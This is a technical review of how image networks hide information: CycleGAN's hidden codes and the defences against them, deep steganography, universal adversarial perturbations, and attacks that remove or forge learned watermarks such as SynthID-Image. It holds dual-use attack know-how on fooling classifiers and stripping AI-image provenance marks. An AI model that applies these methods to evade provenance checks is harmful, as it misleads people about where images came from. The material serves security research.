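SN also favours the noise defence by design. A conference reviewer of Bashkirova and colleagues' paper pointed out that training with noise should directly improve a score that measures noise tolerance. The improvement might come from training on noisy maps, in which case it would be weak evidence that the hidden code was suppressed. A fairer test would suppress the code in some other way and then measure noise sensitivity. The guess defence attempted this, and on Google Maps it barely changed SN.

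### Noise leaves room for a sturdier code

The noise-defended model's RH of 12.3 on Google Maps suggests that noise only partly fixes hiding in CycleGAN, although *StegoGAN* says people often regard the hiding as a quirk that noise or blur can easily fix. A rough calculation made for this report shows why a partial fix is plausible.

Suppose $F$ may change each colour value by about 3 levels without the discriminator noticing, and the defence adds Gaussian noise of 8 levels. Information theory gives the most that each colour value can then reliably carry:

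$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{3^2}{8^2}\right) \approx 0.095 \text{ bits}$$

Over a 256 by 256 colour image, this comes to about 2.3 kilobytes, a tenth of the 24 kilobytes available without noise but enough for a crude version of the photograph. To use this capacity, the generators would have to spread each piece of information over many pixels. Engineers train for this kind of redundancy when they want a watermark to survive tampering, so noise during training could in principle produce a hidden code that is harder to destroy.

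### Hiding where no information has to be lost

Two results suggest that the standard explanation for the hidden code is incomplete at best. According to that explanation, the code arises because a map cannot visibly show the detail in a photograph.

In the actor-to-actor experiment, the translation did not have to lose any information. With the cycle-loss weights unchanged, adding noise reduced the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2 and SN from 6.5 to 1.1. Since the translation improved when hiding became harder, CycleGAN had probably been using the hidden code as a shortcut instead of learning the correct pose. However, the starting SN was far below the 251 and 447 on the other datasets. If the scores share a scale, lost information may still make the problem much worse.

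Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report an even clearer case in *Focus on Content not Noise*. They trained CycleGAN to turn simple masks, which mark the positions and outlines of cell nuclei, into realistic microscope images. These images are more detailed than the masks and could visibly show everything in them. Yet one generated image showed only a single nucleus, and the other generator still recovered the full mask from it almost perfectly. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator hardly reacts to missing nuclei because an image with fewer nuclei looks just as real.

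If this is right, a network can learn to hide information whenever it is rewarded for reconstruction and the check on the visible content is weak. Adding a separate channel for lost detail, such as the auxiliary variable, would not always prevent this.

### Filtering instead of noise

Utz and colleagues removed the hidden signal with a filter similar to the one inside JPEG compression. The filter splits the generated image into coarse and fine patterns and deletes the finest half before the image reaches the second generator. The discriminator still receives the unfiltered version. They compared the filter with added noise and a fixed denoising network, training each version three times.

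Utz and colleagues scored each method by training a separate network to find nuclei, using the generated images and reconstructed masks, and then testing it on real images. A mask containing nuclei that are missing from its image gives this network wrong training labels, so hiding should reduce the score. On the more varied of the two datasets, with a strict standard for matching outlines, the F1 score (which penalizes both missed nuclei and false detections) rose from 43.3% with ordinary CycleGAN to 67.4% with the filter. The denoising network gave 62.4%, although some of its masks still contained nuclei that were absent from the image. Noise gave 44.5%, and its results varied enormously between runs. The researchers judged that noise removed the hidden signal but probably made training less stable.

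These scores show that hiding information does practical harm, but they don't measure vulnerability to attack. Filtering might even leave the second generator more vulnerable than adding noise does. Noise trains the generator to ignore small disturbances, whereas a filter only keeps fine patterns from reaching it during reconstruction. The generator might therefore still respond to fine patterns if an attacker submits an unfiltered image, though nobody appears to have tested this.

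### What the defences would do to an attacker

None of these experiments used optimised attacks, so they don't show whether suppressing the code would stop the steering that Chu and colleagues demonstrated. Bashkirova and colleagues note that training with noise amounts to penalising large gradients, which should make attacks harder. The size of this effect depends on which gradients shrink.

Let $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ be the gains of $G$ in different directions. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each colour value spreads over all of them, while an attacker with a total budget of $\varepsilon$ (an $\ell_2$ norm) can put everything into the most sensitive one:

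$$\text{noise: } \; \mathbb{E}\|\text{change}\|^2 \approx \sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \; \max\|\text{change}\|^2 \approx \varepsilon^2 s_1^2$$

A generator could have a gain of 20 in one direction and 5 in each of 10,000 others. If training eliminated the 10,000 smaller gains, the squared response to noise would fall by more than 99%, but an attacker could use the remaining direction exactly as before.

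Even so, the defence would have helped in this example, because an attacker left with a single direction could not control a whole photograph. A noise defence may therefore protect better against steering than against disruption. Researchers could test this by repeating the optimisation of Chu and colleagues on a noise-defended CycleGAN and an undefended one with the same loss weights.

Suppressing the code also seems to make the translations easier to interpret, which bears on the common-cause hypothesis. The guess-defended model's training data contained no white and green trucks. When one appeared in a test frame, the model labelled the green part as vegetation and the white part as building, then reconstructed something that looked roughly like the truck. The label map shows the error and suggests its cause. With an ordinary CycleGAN, the reconstruction can look perfect and hide the error.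 But Bashkirova and colleagues support the interpretability claim with selected examples, and the claim is about the output image. The generators' internal computation may be as opaque as before.

### StegoGAN: moving the hidden information into the open

*StegoGAN* (CVPR 2024) lets the network keep the extra information but passes it along explicitly. It is designed for cases where one kind of image contains things the other never shows, such as place names, which appear on maps but not in aerial photographs. When CycleGAN translates a map into a photograph and back, it has to hide the names in the photograph to recover them. When it translates a photograph into a map, it tends to add made-up names, because its discriminator was trained on maps that have them.

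StegoGAN splits each generator into an encoder, which turns the image into internal features, and a decoder, which turns features into the new image. Let $z = G_{\text{enc}}(y)$ be the features of a map $y$. A small additional network $M$ gives each feature at each location a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it has no counterpart in a photograph. Only the remaining features go into the generated photograph $\hat{x}$, while the others go directly to the decoder that rebuilds the map:

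$$\hat{x} = G_{\text{dec}}\big((1-M(z))\odot z\big), \qquad \hat{y} = F_{\text{dec}}\big(F_{\text{enc}}(\hat{x}+\epsilon) + M(z)\odot z\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is weak noise that disrupts anything still hidden in the photograph. During training, $F$ also receives the extra features from a real map when it translates photographs, so it can satisfy the discriminator without inventing names. After training, $F$ receives only the photograph and omits those features.

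Another loss term keeps the scores in $M$ mostly at zero, since otherwise the network could send everything through the side route. Removing this term made the generated maps far less realistic. According to the appendix of *StegoGAN*, weights for this term from 0.3 to 0.5 worked well on Google Maps, but false motorways started to appear at 0.6.

On French maps with place names, StegoGAN coloured 74.8% of pixels to within 5 levels of the true map, compared with 57.6% for CycleGAN. In a brain-scan task where every test patient was healthy, the share of pixels showing false tumours fell from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000.

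The scores in $M$ also show roughly where the network placed its extra information, although the information itself remains unreadable. In the version whose scores matched the place names best, the overlap with the actual text was 47% (the shared area divided by the combined area). The overlap was only 25% in the version that drew the most accurate maps by the stricter of two colour standards, because its scores also marked features such as rivers and motorways.

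StegoGAN's evaluation measures accuracy and realism but includes no attacks or noise-sensitivity score. Its design closes the side route after training, but $F$'s decoder has still learned to turn certain features into place names. An attacker might be able to alter a photograph so that $F$'s own encoder produces those features.

### Do current translation models still hide information?

Engineers still use cycle-consistent GANs. *Dual-Modal Autofluorescence Microscopy for CycleGAN-Based H&E-like Image Generation in Liver Tissue* (2026) trains one to turn images of unstained tissue into images that look chemically stained, and back again. An accurate reconstruction in such a system is poor evidence that the artificial stain is right, given the missing nuclei that Utz and colleagues found. *Where the Cost Falls* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends an order for adding four improvements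 to a cycle-consistent model, including a different adversarial loss and discriminators that work at several scales, but none of the four targets hidden information.

Many newer translators use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Whether their training rewards hiding information depends on how they preserve the content of the original. In *Frequency-Guided Diffusion for Training-Free Text-Driven Image Translation*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2025) guide an existing diffusion model with coarse and fine patterns from the source image. This method doesn't train a pair of networks together to rebuild the source, so nothing rewards them for developing a hidden code.

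*CycleDiff* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the cycle loss. It uses diffusion models to extract a clean version of the image at each step, and two further networks translate this version to the other domain and back. It also uses discriminators, and its tasks include maps and satellite photographs. All the conditions that led CycleGAN to hide information are therefore present. Diffusion involves a lot of noise, but the cycle loss passes the output of one translation network straight to the other without adding any. Hiding therefore seems likely, but nobody appears to have published a measurement. The palette test would be a simple way to check for hiding on the map task.

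Diffusion models can produce images that carry a recoverable source. *Secret-Stego Dissimilarity as a Design Axis* (2026) describes methods that edit a secret picture's internal representation to create a different, plausible picture from which the receiver can recover the whole original. In two earlier systems of this kind, recognisable shapes from the secret remained visible in the result. All these methods were designed to hide images, so they don't show that a diffusion translator would learn to do so without being designed to.

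## Hidden images and universal perturbations compared

CycleGAN learned to hide detail without anyone designing it to. In deep steganography, engineers train networks to hide a whole picture inside another, using a pattern people cannot see. Image classifiers also respond to patterns people cannot see. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's answer on most images.

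In 2021 a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) argued that hidden images and universal perturbations work for the same reason: neural networks are highly sensitive to fine detail. Two members of the group, Benz and Zhang, sum this up as "What you see is not what the machine sees" in their lecture slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Beyond*.

### How a network hides one image in another

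In the standard design, which Baluja introduced in 2017, a hiding network receives a cover image $C$ and a secret image $S$ and produces the carrier $C'$. A second network, the decoder, receives only the carrier and outputs its reconstruction $S'$. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

$$\|C' - C\| + \beta\,\|S' - S\|,$$

so the carrier has to look like the cover and the reconstruction has to look like the secret. This hides up to 24 bits per pixel, compared with less than 0.5 for traditional steganography. The decoder recovers the secret only approximately, however, and another network can learn to detect that a carrier contains something.

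The hiding network can adapt its code to each cover, which makes the code hard to study separately. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *UDH* (short for universal deep hiding), removed this possibility. Their hiding network $H$ sees only the secret, and its output is added to a randomly chosen cover:

$$C' = C + H(S)$$

The carriers differed from their covers by an average of 2.35 brightness levels out of 255, and the recovered secrets differed from the originals by 3.56. The standard design's averages were 2.68 and 3.50, so adapting to the cover brought little benefit on ordinary photographs.

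This decoder is built so that anyone who has $H$ can make it output a chosen picture by adding a faint pattern to almost any photograph. Chu and colleagues did much the same to CycleGAN by gradient descent. The bound on amplification derived for CycleGAN applies here too. If two secrets differ by 60 levels, their reconstructions typically differ by at least about 53, while the patterns that encode them differ by at most about 4.7. The decoder must therefore amplify some differences by a factor of at least 11.

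An attacker may not need the original hiding network. Zhang and colleagues froze the decoder from a standard system, which is built to reveal hidden pictures, and trained a new hiding network to work with it. Without a cover, the decoder recovered the secrets with an average error of only 1.96 levels.

### One pattern for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that satisfies

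$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\left[f(x+v) \ne f(x)\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern and $\delta$ is the share of images on which it may fail. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that would, then shrinks the pattern to fit the limit if necessary.

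The patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen photographs, depending on the classifier, without changing any pixel value by more than 10 levels. A pattern built for the classifier VGG-19 also changed at least 53.6% of the labels given by each of five other classifiers. An attacker can compute the pattern in advance and add it to any new image, whereas an ordinary adversarial example requires a new computation for each image.

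A universal perturbation seems to work rather like a hidden picture. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) gave a classifier a photograph, a faint universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion", and the sum of the two. They compared the scores the classifier assigned to all 1,000 of its classes for each input. The scores for the sum resembled those for the perturbation and were almost uncorrelated with those for the photograph. The classifier was in effect responding to the perturbation, while the photograph acted as noise.

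Adversarial examples built for one particular image behaved differently. The scores produced by the perturbation alone had little to do with the final answer, so it apparently worked only together with its image. The main analysis used one randomly chosen photograph, but an attack based on the same idea supports it. If photographs act merely as noise relative to the pattern, an attacker should be able to train the pattern on unrelated photographs. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that a pattern trained this way changed 92.2% of labels on the classifier VGG16, compared with 94.3% for one trained on the classifier's own kind of data. The drop was larger on the classifier ResNet152, from 90.1% to 79.9%.

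### Why the hidden pattern is fine-grained

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next and make up fine texture and sharp edges. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, which blurs the image, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones. Most of the energy in a natural photograph is in its low frequencies.

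Universal deep hiding produces mostly high-frequency patterns, even where the secret is a smooth patch of sky. The KAIST group's explanation is that the decoder receives only the sum of a cover and a hidden pattern, and could not reliably separate the two if both were smooth.

To test this, the group replaced the hiding network with a fixed rule that divided every pixel value of the secret by 10, and trained only the decoder. The decoder recovered the secret reasonably well without a cover but failed with one. The secret therefore had to be faint and also look unlike the cover.

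Changing the cover led to the same conclusion. With natural photographs as secrets, the average recovery error was 1.85 levels when the cover was a single colour, 3.52 when it was a natural photograph and 98.33 when it was random noise, which is full of high frequencies.

Hiding networks that can adapt to the cover also use high frequencies. When Zhang and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of carriers from the standard design, the decoder recovered nothing. They also paired each design's hiding network with the other's decoder, and for some images the shapes of the secret objects were still clearly visible. Networks that had never trained together had evidently learned similar codes. This fits the group's account, since in both designs the decoder has to find the secret without seeing the original cover.

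### Hybrid images

The KAIST group then tested whether VGG19, an ordinary classifier not trained to read hidden pictures, also favours fine detail. They gave it hybrid images that combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. The cutoff in the table is the width of the block of low frequencies taken from the first photograph. A cutoff of 24 includes waves that repeat up to about 12 times across the picture.

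| Cutoff | Fine image alone | Coarse image alone | Hybrid: label of fine image | Hybrid: label of coarse image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.1% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 31.1% | 10.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 41.8% | 6.1% | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 53.3% | 3.0% | 34.3% | 0.2% |

The top row is the most informative because there the classifier could recognise either image alone with roughly similar accuracy. When shown the hybrid, it gave the fine image's label about 18 times as often as the coarse image's. The group reports that people mostly see the coarse image in the same hybrid, but this was their own visual impression, not the result of an experiment with participants.

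This is good evidence that fine detail can override coarse content in this classifier. But filtered images look unlike anything in its training data, and most of its predictions on the hybrids matched neither photograph.

### Smooth patterns work less well

If both effects depend on fine detail, smoothing the patterns should weaken both effects. When the KAIST group penalized roughness while training each kind of pattern, universal perturbations fooled the classifier less often, and hidden pictures were recovered less accurately. Blurring the universal perturbations with a low-pass filter also weakened them, while removing their low frequencies weakened them only slightly. With a cutoff of 60, a high-pass filtered universal perturbation still changed 90.1% of VGG19's labels, down from 94.4% without filtering. The group concluded that universal perturbations that work on most images are "strictly"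 a high-frequency phenomenon.

The comparison somewhat favours high frequencies because there are many more of them. VGG19 normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 50,176 frequency components per colour channel. A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 60 leaves the attacker 3,600 of these, or about 7%, while a high-pass filter with the same cutoff leaves the other 93%. Smooth perturbations may therefore fail partly because the attacker has fewer ways to adjust them. A fairer test would give both attacks the same number of components.

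Universal patterns also exist outside the finest detail if the attacker may use larger changes. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added single waves to photographs and found that an ordinary classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves reduced its accuracy to less than 10%, though people could still recognise the photographs. These waves were considerably stronger than a typical universal perturbation, so they do not contradict the group's results for faint patterns, but they do suggest that "strictly" is too strong.

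### One pattern that does both jobs

The KAIST group also trained a hiding network whose patterns had to both carry a recoverable secret and fool a particular classifier. The training loss was the usual one for hiding plus a small term that rewarded wrong answers from the classifier. No pixel value could change by more than 10 levels.

| Classifier | Labels changed | Average error in recovered secret (levels) |
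|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.8% | 13.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 85.0% | 8.9 |
| VGG16 | 92.7% | 14.2 |
| VGG19 | 95.8% | 11.1 |
| ResNet152 | 90.3% | 11.9 |

Hiding an image in the perturbation barely weakened the attack. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, the group's ordinary universal perturbations changed 88.9% of GoogLeNet's labels and 95.0% of VGG19's. The hidden images were degraded more, with errors 2.5 to 4 times those of universal deep hiding alone.

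The result is weak evidence that the two effects have the same cause. The classifier and the decoder perform different tasks, and an image has more than 100,000 colour values, so a pattern could easily contain one component that fools the classifier and another that holds the hidden picture. A more direct test would be to train a hiding network without the extra term and check whether its patterns also fool classifiers more often than random high-frequency noise of the same strength.

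### The cosine of 0.74

The group's most direct statistical evidence comes from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ranked the classes by how often a universal attack succeeded on their images, and again by how large the error was when recovering hidden pictures. The cosine similarity between the two rankings was 0.74, which they describe as a high linear correlation. They attribute it to the images' high-frequency content, because ranking the classes by that content gave cosine similarities of 0.68 with the attack success ranking and 0.77 with the recovery error ranking.

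But two completely unrelated rankings also have a cosine of about 0.75, unless one first subtracts the average rank. Ranks are all positive numbers, so the two lists point in broadly the same direction whatever their order. For ranks from 1 to $n$, the expected cosine is

$$\frac{n\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2}{\frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}} = \frac{3(n+1)}{2(2n+1)},$$

which is $3003/4002 \approx 0.750$ for $n = 1000$. Even two exactly opposite rankings have a cosine of 0.50. If $\rho$ is the ordinary rank correlation, which is zero for unrelated lists, then the uncentred cosine is approximately $0.75 + 0.25\rho$.

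The interpretation of these figures therefore depends on whether the group centred the ranks, a detail the article's account of the result does not include. If they did not, 0.74 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.04, which is indistinguishable from chance, and the other two figures correspond to about −0.28 and +0.08.

The evidence is mixed on whether the article's cosine measure subtracts the average. The article cites the group's 2020 paper for the measure, and in that paper Zhang and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which does subtract it. But the group also found that classes with more fine detail resist the attack better, so attack success and high-frequency content should be negatively correlated. A centred figure of +0.68 would then make sense only if one of the lists was reversed, whereas an uncentred figure would be positive without any reversal.

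If the ranks were centred, 0.74 is a strong correlation, but frequency explains only part of it. Using the three reported figures, the correlation between attack success and recovery error after accounting for frequency is

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.68 \times 0.77}{\sqrt{(1-0.68^2)(1-0.77^2)}} \approx 0.46.$$

So either the frequency measure is crude or something else also links the two tasks. The figure is weak evidence until someone recomputes it from the original lists.

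The behavior of individual classes supports the argument better. In a universal attack designed to make VGG19 classify images as "red panda", the success rate was about 40% for the most resistant classes and 100% for the least resistant. The resistant classes included peacocks, whose feathers have fine, repeated patterns, and the vulnerable ones included plain white washbasins. Fine detail in an image seems to drown out a universal perturbation, just as a noisy cover image drowns out a hidden picture.

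### Ordinary adversarial examples use other frequencies too

The evidence for high frequencies is much weaker for attacks designed for a single image. Yin and colleagues ran PGD against a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the perturbations were spread about evenly across frequencies. They looked high-frequency only when compared with natural photographs. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and resembled natural images.

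Yin and colleagues themselves point out that such measurements are limited because the spectrum depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation. Low frequencies are not necessarily safe just because one attack uses high frequencies. A better test is to confine the attacker to one band and see what they can still do there.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports this test for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On 400 examples, with changes of up to 8 levels, attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded 79.0% of the time, and those restricted to high frequencies succeeded 82.3% of the time. This small difference makes it unlikely that these models are vulnerable mainly because of fine detail.

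Which frequencies reduce accuracy also depends on the kind of network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, built ordinary adversarial examples and then gradually restored their frequencies, starting with the lowest. Convolutional networks, the type used in all the KAIST experiments described here, lost accuracy mainly when the middle and high frequencies returned. Vision transformers, a newer type that processes an image as a sequence of patches, lost accuracy earlier, when the low and middle frequencies returned.

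Training data also affects which frequencies attacks rely on. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that attacks on a normally trained ImageNet transformer rely less on high frequencies than attacks on its CIFAR-10 counterpart. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) likewise finds that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

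These findings can be reconciled with the KAIST results. A universal perturbation and a hidden picture both have to remain readable on top of an arbitrary photograph, and photographs interfere least at high frequencies. An attack on one known image doesn't have this problem, because the attacker can build the perturbation around that image's content. On this view, universal perturbations and hidden pictures resemble each other largely because they have to meet similar requirements. Sensitivity to fine detail makes both possible, but it doesn't explain adversarial vulnerability in general.

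### Filtering destroys the picture but not the vulnerability

A low-pass filter that stops a decoder from reading hidden pictures does not make a classifier robust. Chen and colleagues found that filtering adversarial examples raised the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 40% at best. Those examples were not designed to survive the filter. An attacker who knew about it could search for low-frequency perturbations instead, so Yin and colleagues do not expect JPEG compression or similar defences to withstand a determined attack.

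Retraining on universal perturbations also gives limited protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a classifier further on images containing such patterns, then computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The new pattern still changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before retraining. Adversarial training works better against small changes, but it makes networks rely more on low frequencies, which can make them less accurate on images altered in other ways. In one result that Yin and colleagues cite, it reduced accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

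This shift towards low frequencies may also help explain why robust networks often seem easier to interpret. When displayed as images, the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier tend to show recognisable shapes, while those of an ordinary classifier look like noise. Yin and colleagues suggest this could be because the gradients are smoother. Researchers who generate images to show what a network responds to already deliberately favour low frequencies, because people recognise the results more easily. If Yin and colleagues are right, the link between robustness and ease of interpretation is partly due to what people find easy to see.

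## Learned watermarks: removal and forgery

A watermark is a short hidden message in an image, often just a sign that the image came from an AI model. Unlike the pictures hidden by deep steganography, it has to survive cropping, compression and deliberate attempts to remove it, so engineers have worked hard to protect it and measure how well it survives. They train the network to hide a message of a length they choose, but the network learns the code in training.

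### How HiDDeN learns a code

In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) built what they believe was the first robust watermarking system to use neural networks trained end to end. They reasoned from adversarial examples that if a faint change to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer, a faint change should also be able to carry a message.

An encoder takes a cover image $I$ and a string of bits $M$, and produces a marked image $I'$. A distortion layer then damages the marked image, for instance by blurring it, cropping it or imitating JPEG compression. The decoder sees only the damaged image and estimates the bits, $M'$. A discriminator, like the one in a GAN, tries to tell marked images from covers. The encoder and decoder train together to minimise

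$$\mathbb{E}_{I,M}\left[\frac{\|M-M'\|_2^2}{L} + \lambda_I\,\frac{\|I-I'\|_2^2}{CHW} + \lambda_G\log\left(1-A(I')\right)\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of bits, $CHW$ is the number of colour values in the image, and $A(I')$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is an unmarked cover. (The paper's text defines $A$ as the opposite probability, but its formulas only work this way round.) The three terms penalise misread bits, large changes to the image and marks that the discriminator can spot.

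This loss does not specify what the mark should look like, and networks with different random starting weights learn different codes. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues tested this with a program that detects hidden messages. When the program had access to the trained model, it distinguished marked images from unmarked ones 98% of the time. When it had only five models trained identically from other starting weights, it scored 50%, no better than chance. It scored 68% to 70% on three traditional hiding methods.

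This seems to conflict with the KAIST group's finding that separately trained networks could partly read each other's hidden pictures, possibly because a faint copy of a picture keeps its shapes under many codes, whereas a network can assign bits to arbitrary patterns.

The distortion layer made a large difference. After real JPEG compression, a model trained without distortions recovered 50% of its bits, no better than guessing, while a model trained on imitation JPEG recovered 85%. The imitation was necessary because JPEG rounds its values, and gradients cannot usefully pass through rounding. Instead of rounding, the imitation discards much of the fine detail that JPEG would store coarsely.

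### The decoder is a classifier

A decoder that outputs "marked" or "unmarked" is a classifier with two classes, and one that reads 30 bits amounts to 30 such classifiers. Attackers can therefore use adversarial examples against either kind. Removal is a form of disruption in which the attacker alters a marked image so that the decoder fails to detect the mark. Forgery is a form of steering in which the attacker makes the decoder find a particular mark in an image that the mark's owner never approved. An attacker can use removal to pass off an AI-generated image as a photograph, and forgery to blame a company for an image it didn't make or to discredit a real photograph as AI-generated.

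Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, pointed out that researchers in watermarking and machine learning had been developing the same attacks in parallel without noticing. In what the watermarking literature calls an oracle attack, someone who can query a detector $f_w$ looks for the smallest change $t$ to a marked image $\tilde{x}$ that makes the detector answer $y^-$, "no mark":

$$\arg\min_t\; d(t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_w(\tilde{x}+t) = y^-$$

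Replace $y^-$ with the label an attacker wants and $\tilde{x}$ with any input, and this is a targeted attack on a classifier. The correspondence extends to other attacks and to defences:

| Machine learning | Watermarking | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Oracle attack | The attacker crosses a decision boundary with a small change |
| Model extraction | Watermark estimation | The attacker uses queries to reconstruct the secret, which for a watermark allows both removal and forgery |
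| Randomised classifiers | Randomised detectors | The defender makes the boundary harder to locate |
| No equivalent found in 2017 | Monitoring sequences of queries | The defender looks for someone probing the boundary |

Quiring and colleagues then adapted a defence from machine learning to a watermark detector, which returned random outputs whenever a query differed too much from any plausible version of the marked image. In tests on 50 photographs, this stopped a strong oracle attack when the plausibility threshold was within a suitable range. With a looser threshold, the attack again removed the mark while keeping good image quality.

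The watermark in that experiment was a random pattern added to the pixels, and the detector measured how well an image correlated with that pattern. The detector was easy to attack even though it was easy to inspect, as was the linear digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues attacked.

In fact, no invisible watermark can withstand every change as large as the mark itself. Suppose that marking an image changes it by a distance $\varepsilon$. The unmarked original is then within $\varepsilon$ of the marked copy, and the detector has to give the two different answers. Now take the image halfway between them. If the detector calls it unmarked, a change of size $\varepsilon/2$ is enough for removal. If the detector calls it marked, the same size of change is enough for forgery. Hence

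$$\min\left(r_{\text{removal}},\, r_{\text{forgery}}\right) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

where each $r$ is the smallest change that achieves the attack on that image. This argument comes from none of the papers discussed here. A detector that may also answer "unsure" can avoid some outright errors, but the attacker still gets an inconclusive result.

The inequality shows that small successful changes exist, but not that an attacker can find them. An attacker who has the decoder's weights can search for them by gradient descent, so a watermark's security depends heavily on what attackers can find out, though they may not need to find out much. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) argues that embedding a mark and removing one are nearly the same optimisation problem, and shows that running another watermark's encoder over a marked image can erase the original mark with little effort.

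### Does training on random distortions stop deliberate removal?

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Like HiDDeN, it uses an encoder and a decoder, and it is trained to withstand a wide range of ordinary edits. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version offered to partner companies, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of marks with edits of random strength and 99.72% with every edit at its most severe. The best competing system detected 90.62% and 83.37%, respectively.

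"Most severe" here means the strongest setting on a fixed list, not a change optimised against the decoder. For optimised changes, Gowal and colleagues write that adversarial training "remains largely unsolved". They say it was enough to enforce adversarial robustness only where attackers have limited information and computing power.

In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who does not know the watermarking scheme and has no access to the detector or to unmarked copies. The attacker uses a public image generator to rebuild each marked image with slightly altered internal features. The researchers tested nine watermarks on 100 images each. For four of these watermarks, the table gives the percentage of bits that the decoder still read correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

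| Watermark | JPEG | Random noise | Simple rebuild (VAE) | MarkNull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 77.9 | 53.9 | 60.8 | 60.6 |
| VINE | 99.7 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| SleeperMark | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 42.9 |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 41.6 |

Ordinary damage barely affects the three newer watermarks, but MarkNull removes most of their message, so surviving random distortions is a poor guide to surviving deliberate removal. The reported average of 53.14% across eight of the watermarks makes the results look a little closer to chance (50%) than they were, because results below 50% cancel out results above it. The typical result was about 7 percentage points from chance, which can be enough to detect a long message.

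Cao and colleagues also attacked the deployed SynthID-Image. They made 20 images with Google's Imagen 3 and used Google's Gemini to check for the mark after each of nine attacks. Eight attacks removed it from all 20 images, though with so few images, a true success rate as low as 86% would be compatible with this result. The ninth, the simple VAE rebuild, removed it from none. Gowal and colleagues had tested SynthID-Image against weak rebuilding attacks of this kind and made sure it resisted them. This seems to have worked, but it did not protect the mark against stronger attacks based on similar ideas.

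These attacks are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nobody optimised them against SynthID's decoder and the changes are fairly large. Even the mild setting of MarkNull that defeated SynthID-Image altered colour values by about 14 levels out of 255 (root mean square), though the image still looked good because the changes follow its content. The attack works mostly by damaging the carrier, so it shows that the mark is fragile but gives little evidence of how easily someone could steer the decoder.

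### Theoretical limits on removal

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, prove that attackers can remove marks made of faint pixel changes by adding noise and then reconstructing the image. A standard result on telling two signals apart in noise shows why, and also what such a guarantee needs. Let $\Delta$ be the Euclidean distance between the marked and unmarked images, and let the attacker add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. Even a detector that knows both images exactly is then limited to

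$$\text{detection rate} \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}) + \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. No later processing can recover what the noise destroyed. With $\Delta = \sigma$ and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detection rate is at most 1.8%.

But $\Delta$ adds up over the whole image. A mark that changes each colour value by 2 levels in a 512 by 512 image has a $\Delta$ of about 1,770. Noise that strong would destroy the picture, since colour values range only from 0 to 255. The guarantee is useful to an attacker only if the noise is added to a compressed representation in which the marked and unmarked images are much closer together. Real detectors are weaker than the ideal one, so attacks can also succeed without the guarantee. Still, both simple rebuilding attacks that Cao and colleagues tried left VINE and SleeperMark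 with more than 90% of their bits.

Zhao and colleagues suggest marks that change an image's content while keeping its meaning similar. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that even these marks can eventually be removed, whether or not they use a secret key, if the attacker can judge the quality of an output and can make small random changes that usually preserve it. The attacker keeps making such changes, discarding any that spoil the picture, until the result is close to a random good picture for the same prompt. A detector with few false alarms will almost never classify such a picture as marked.

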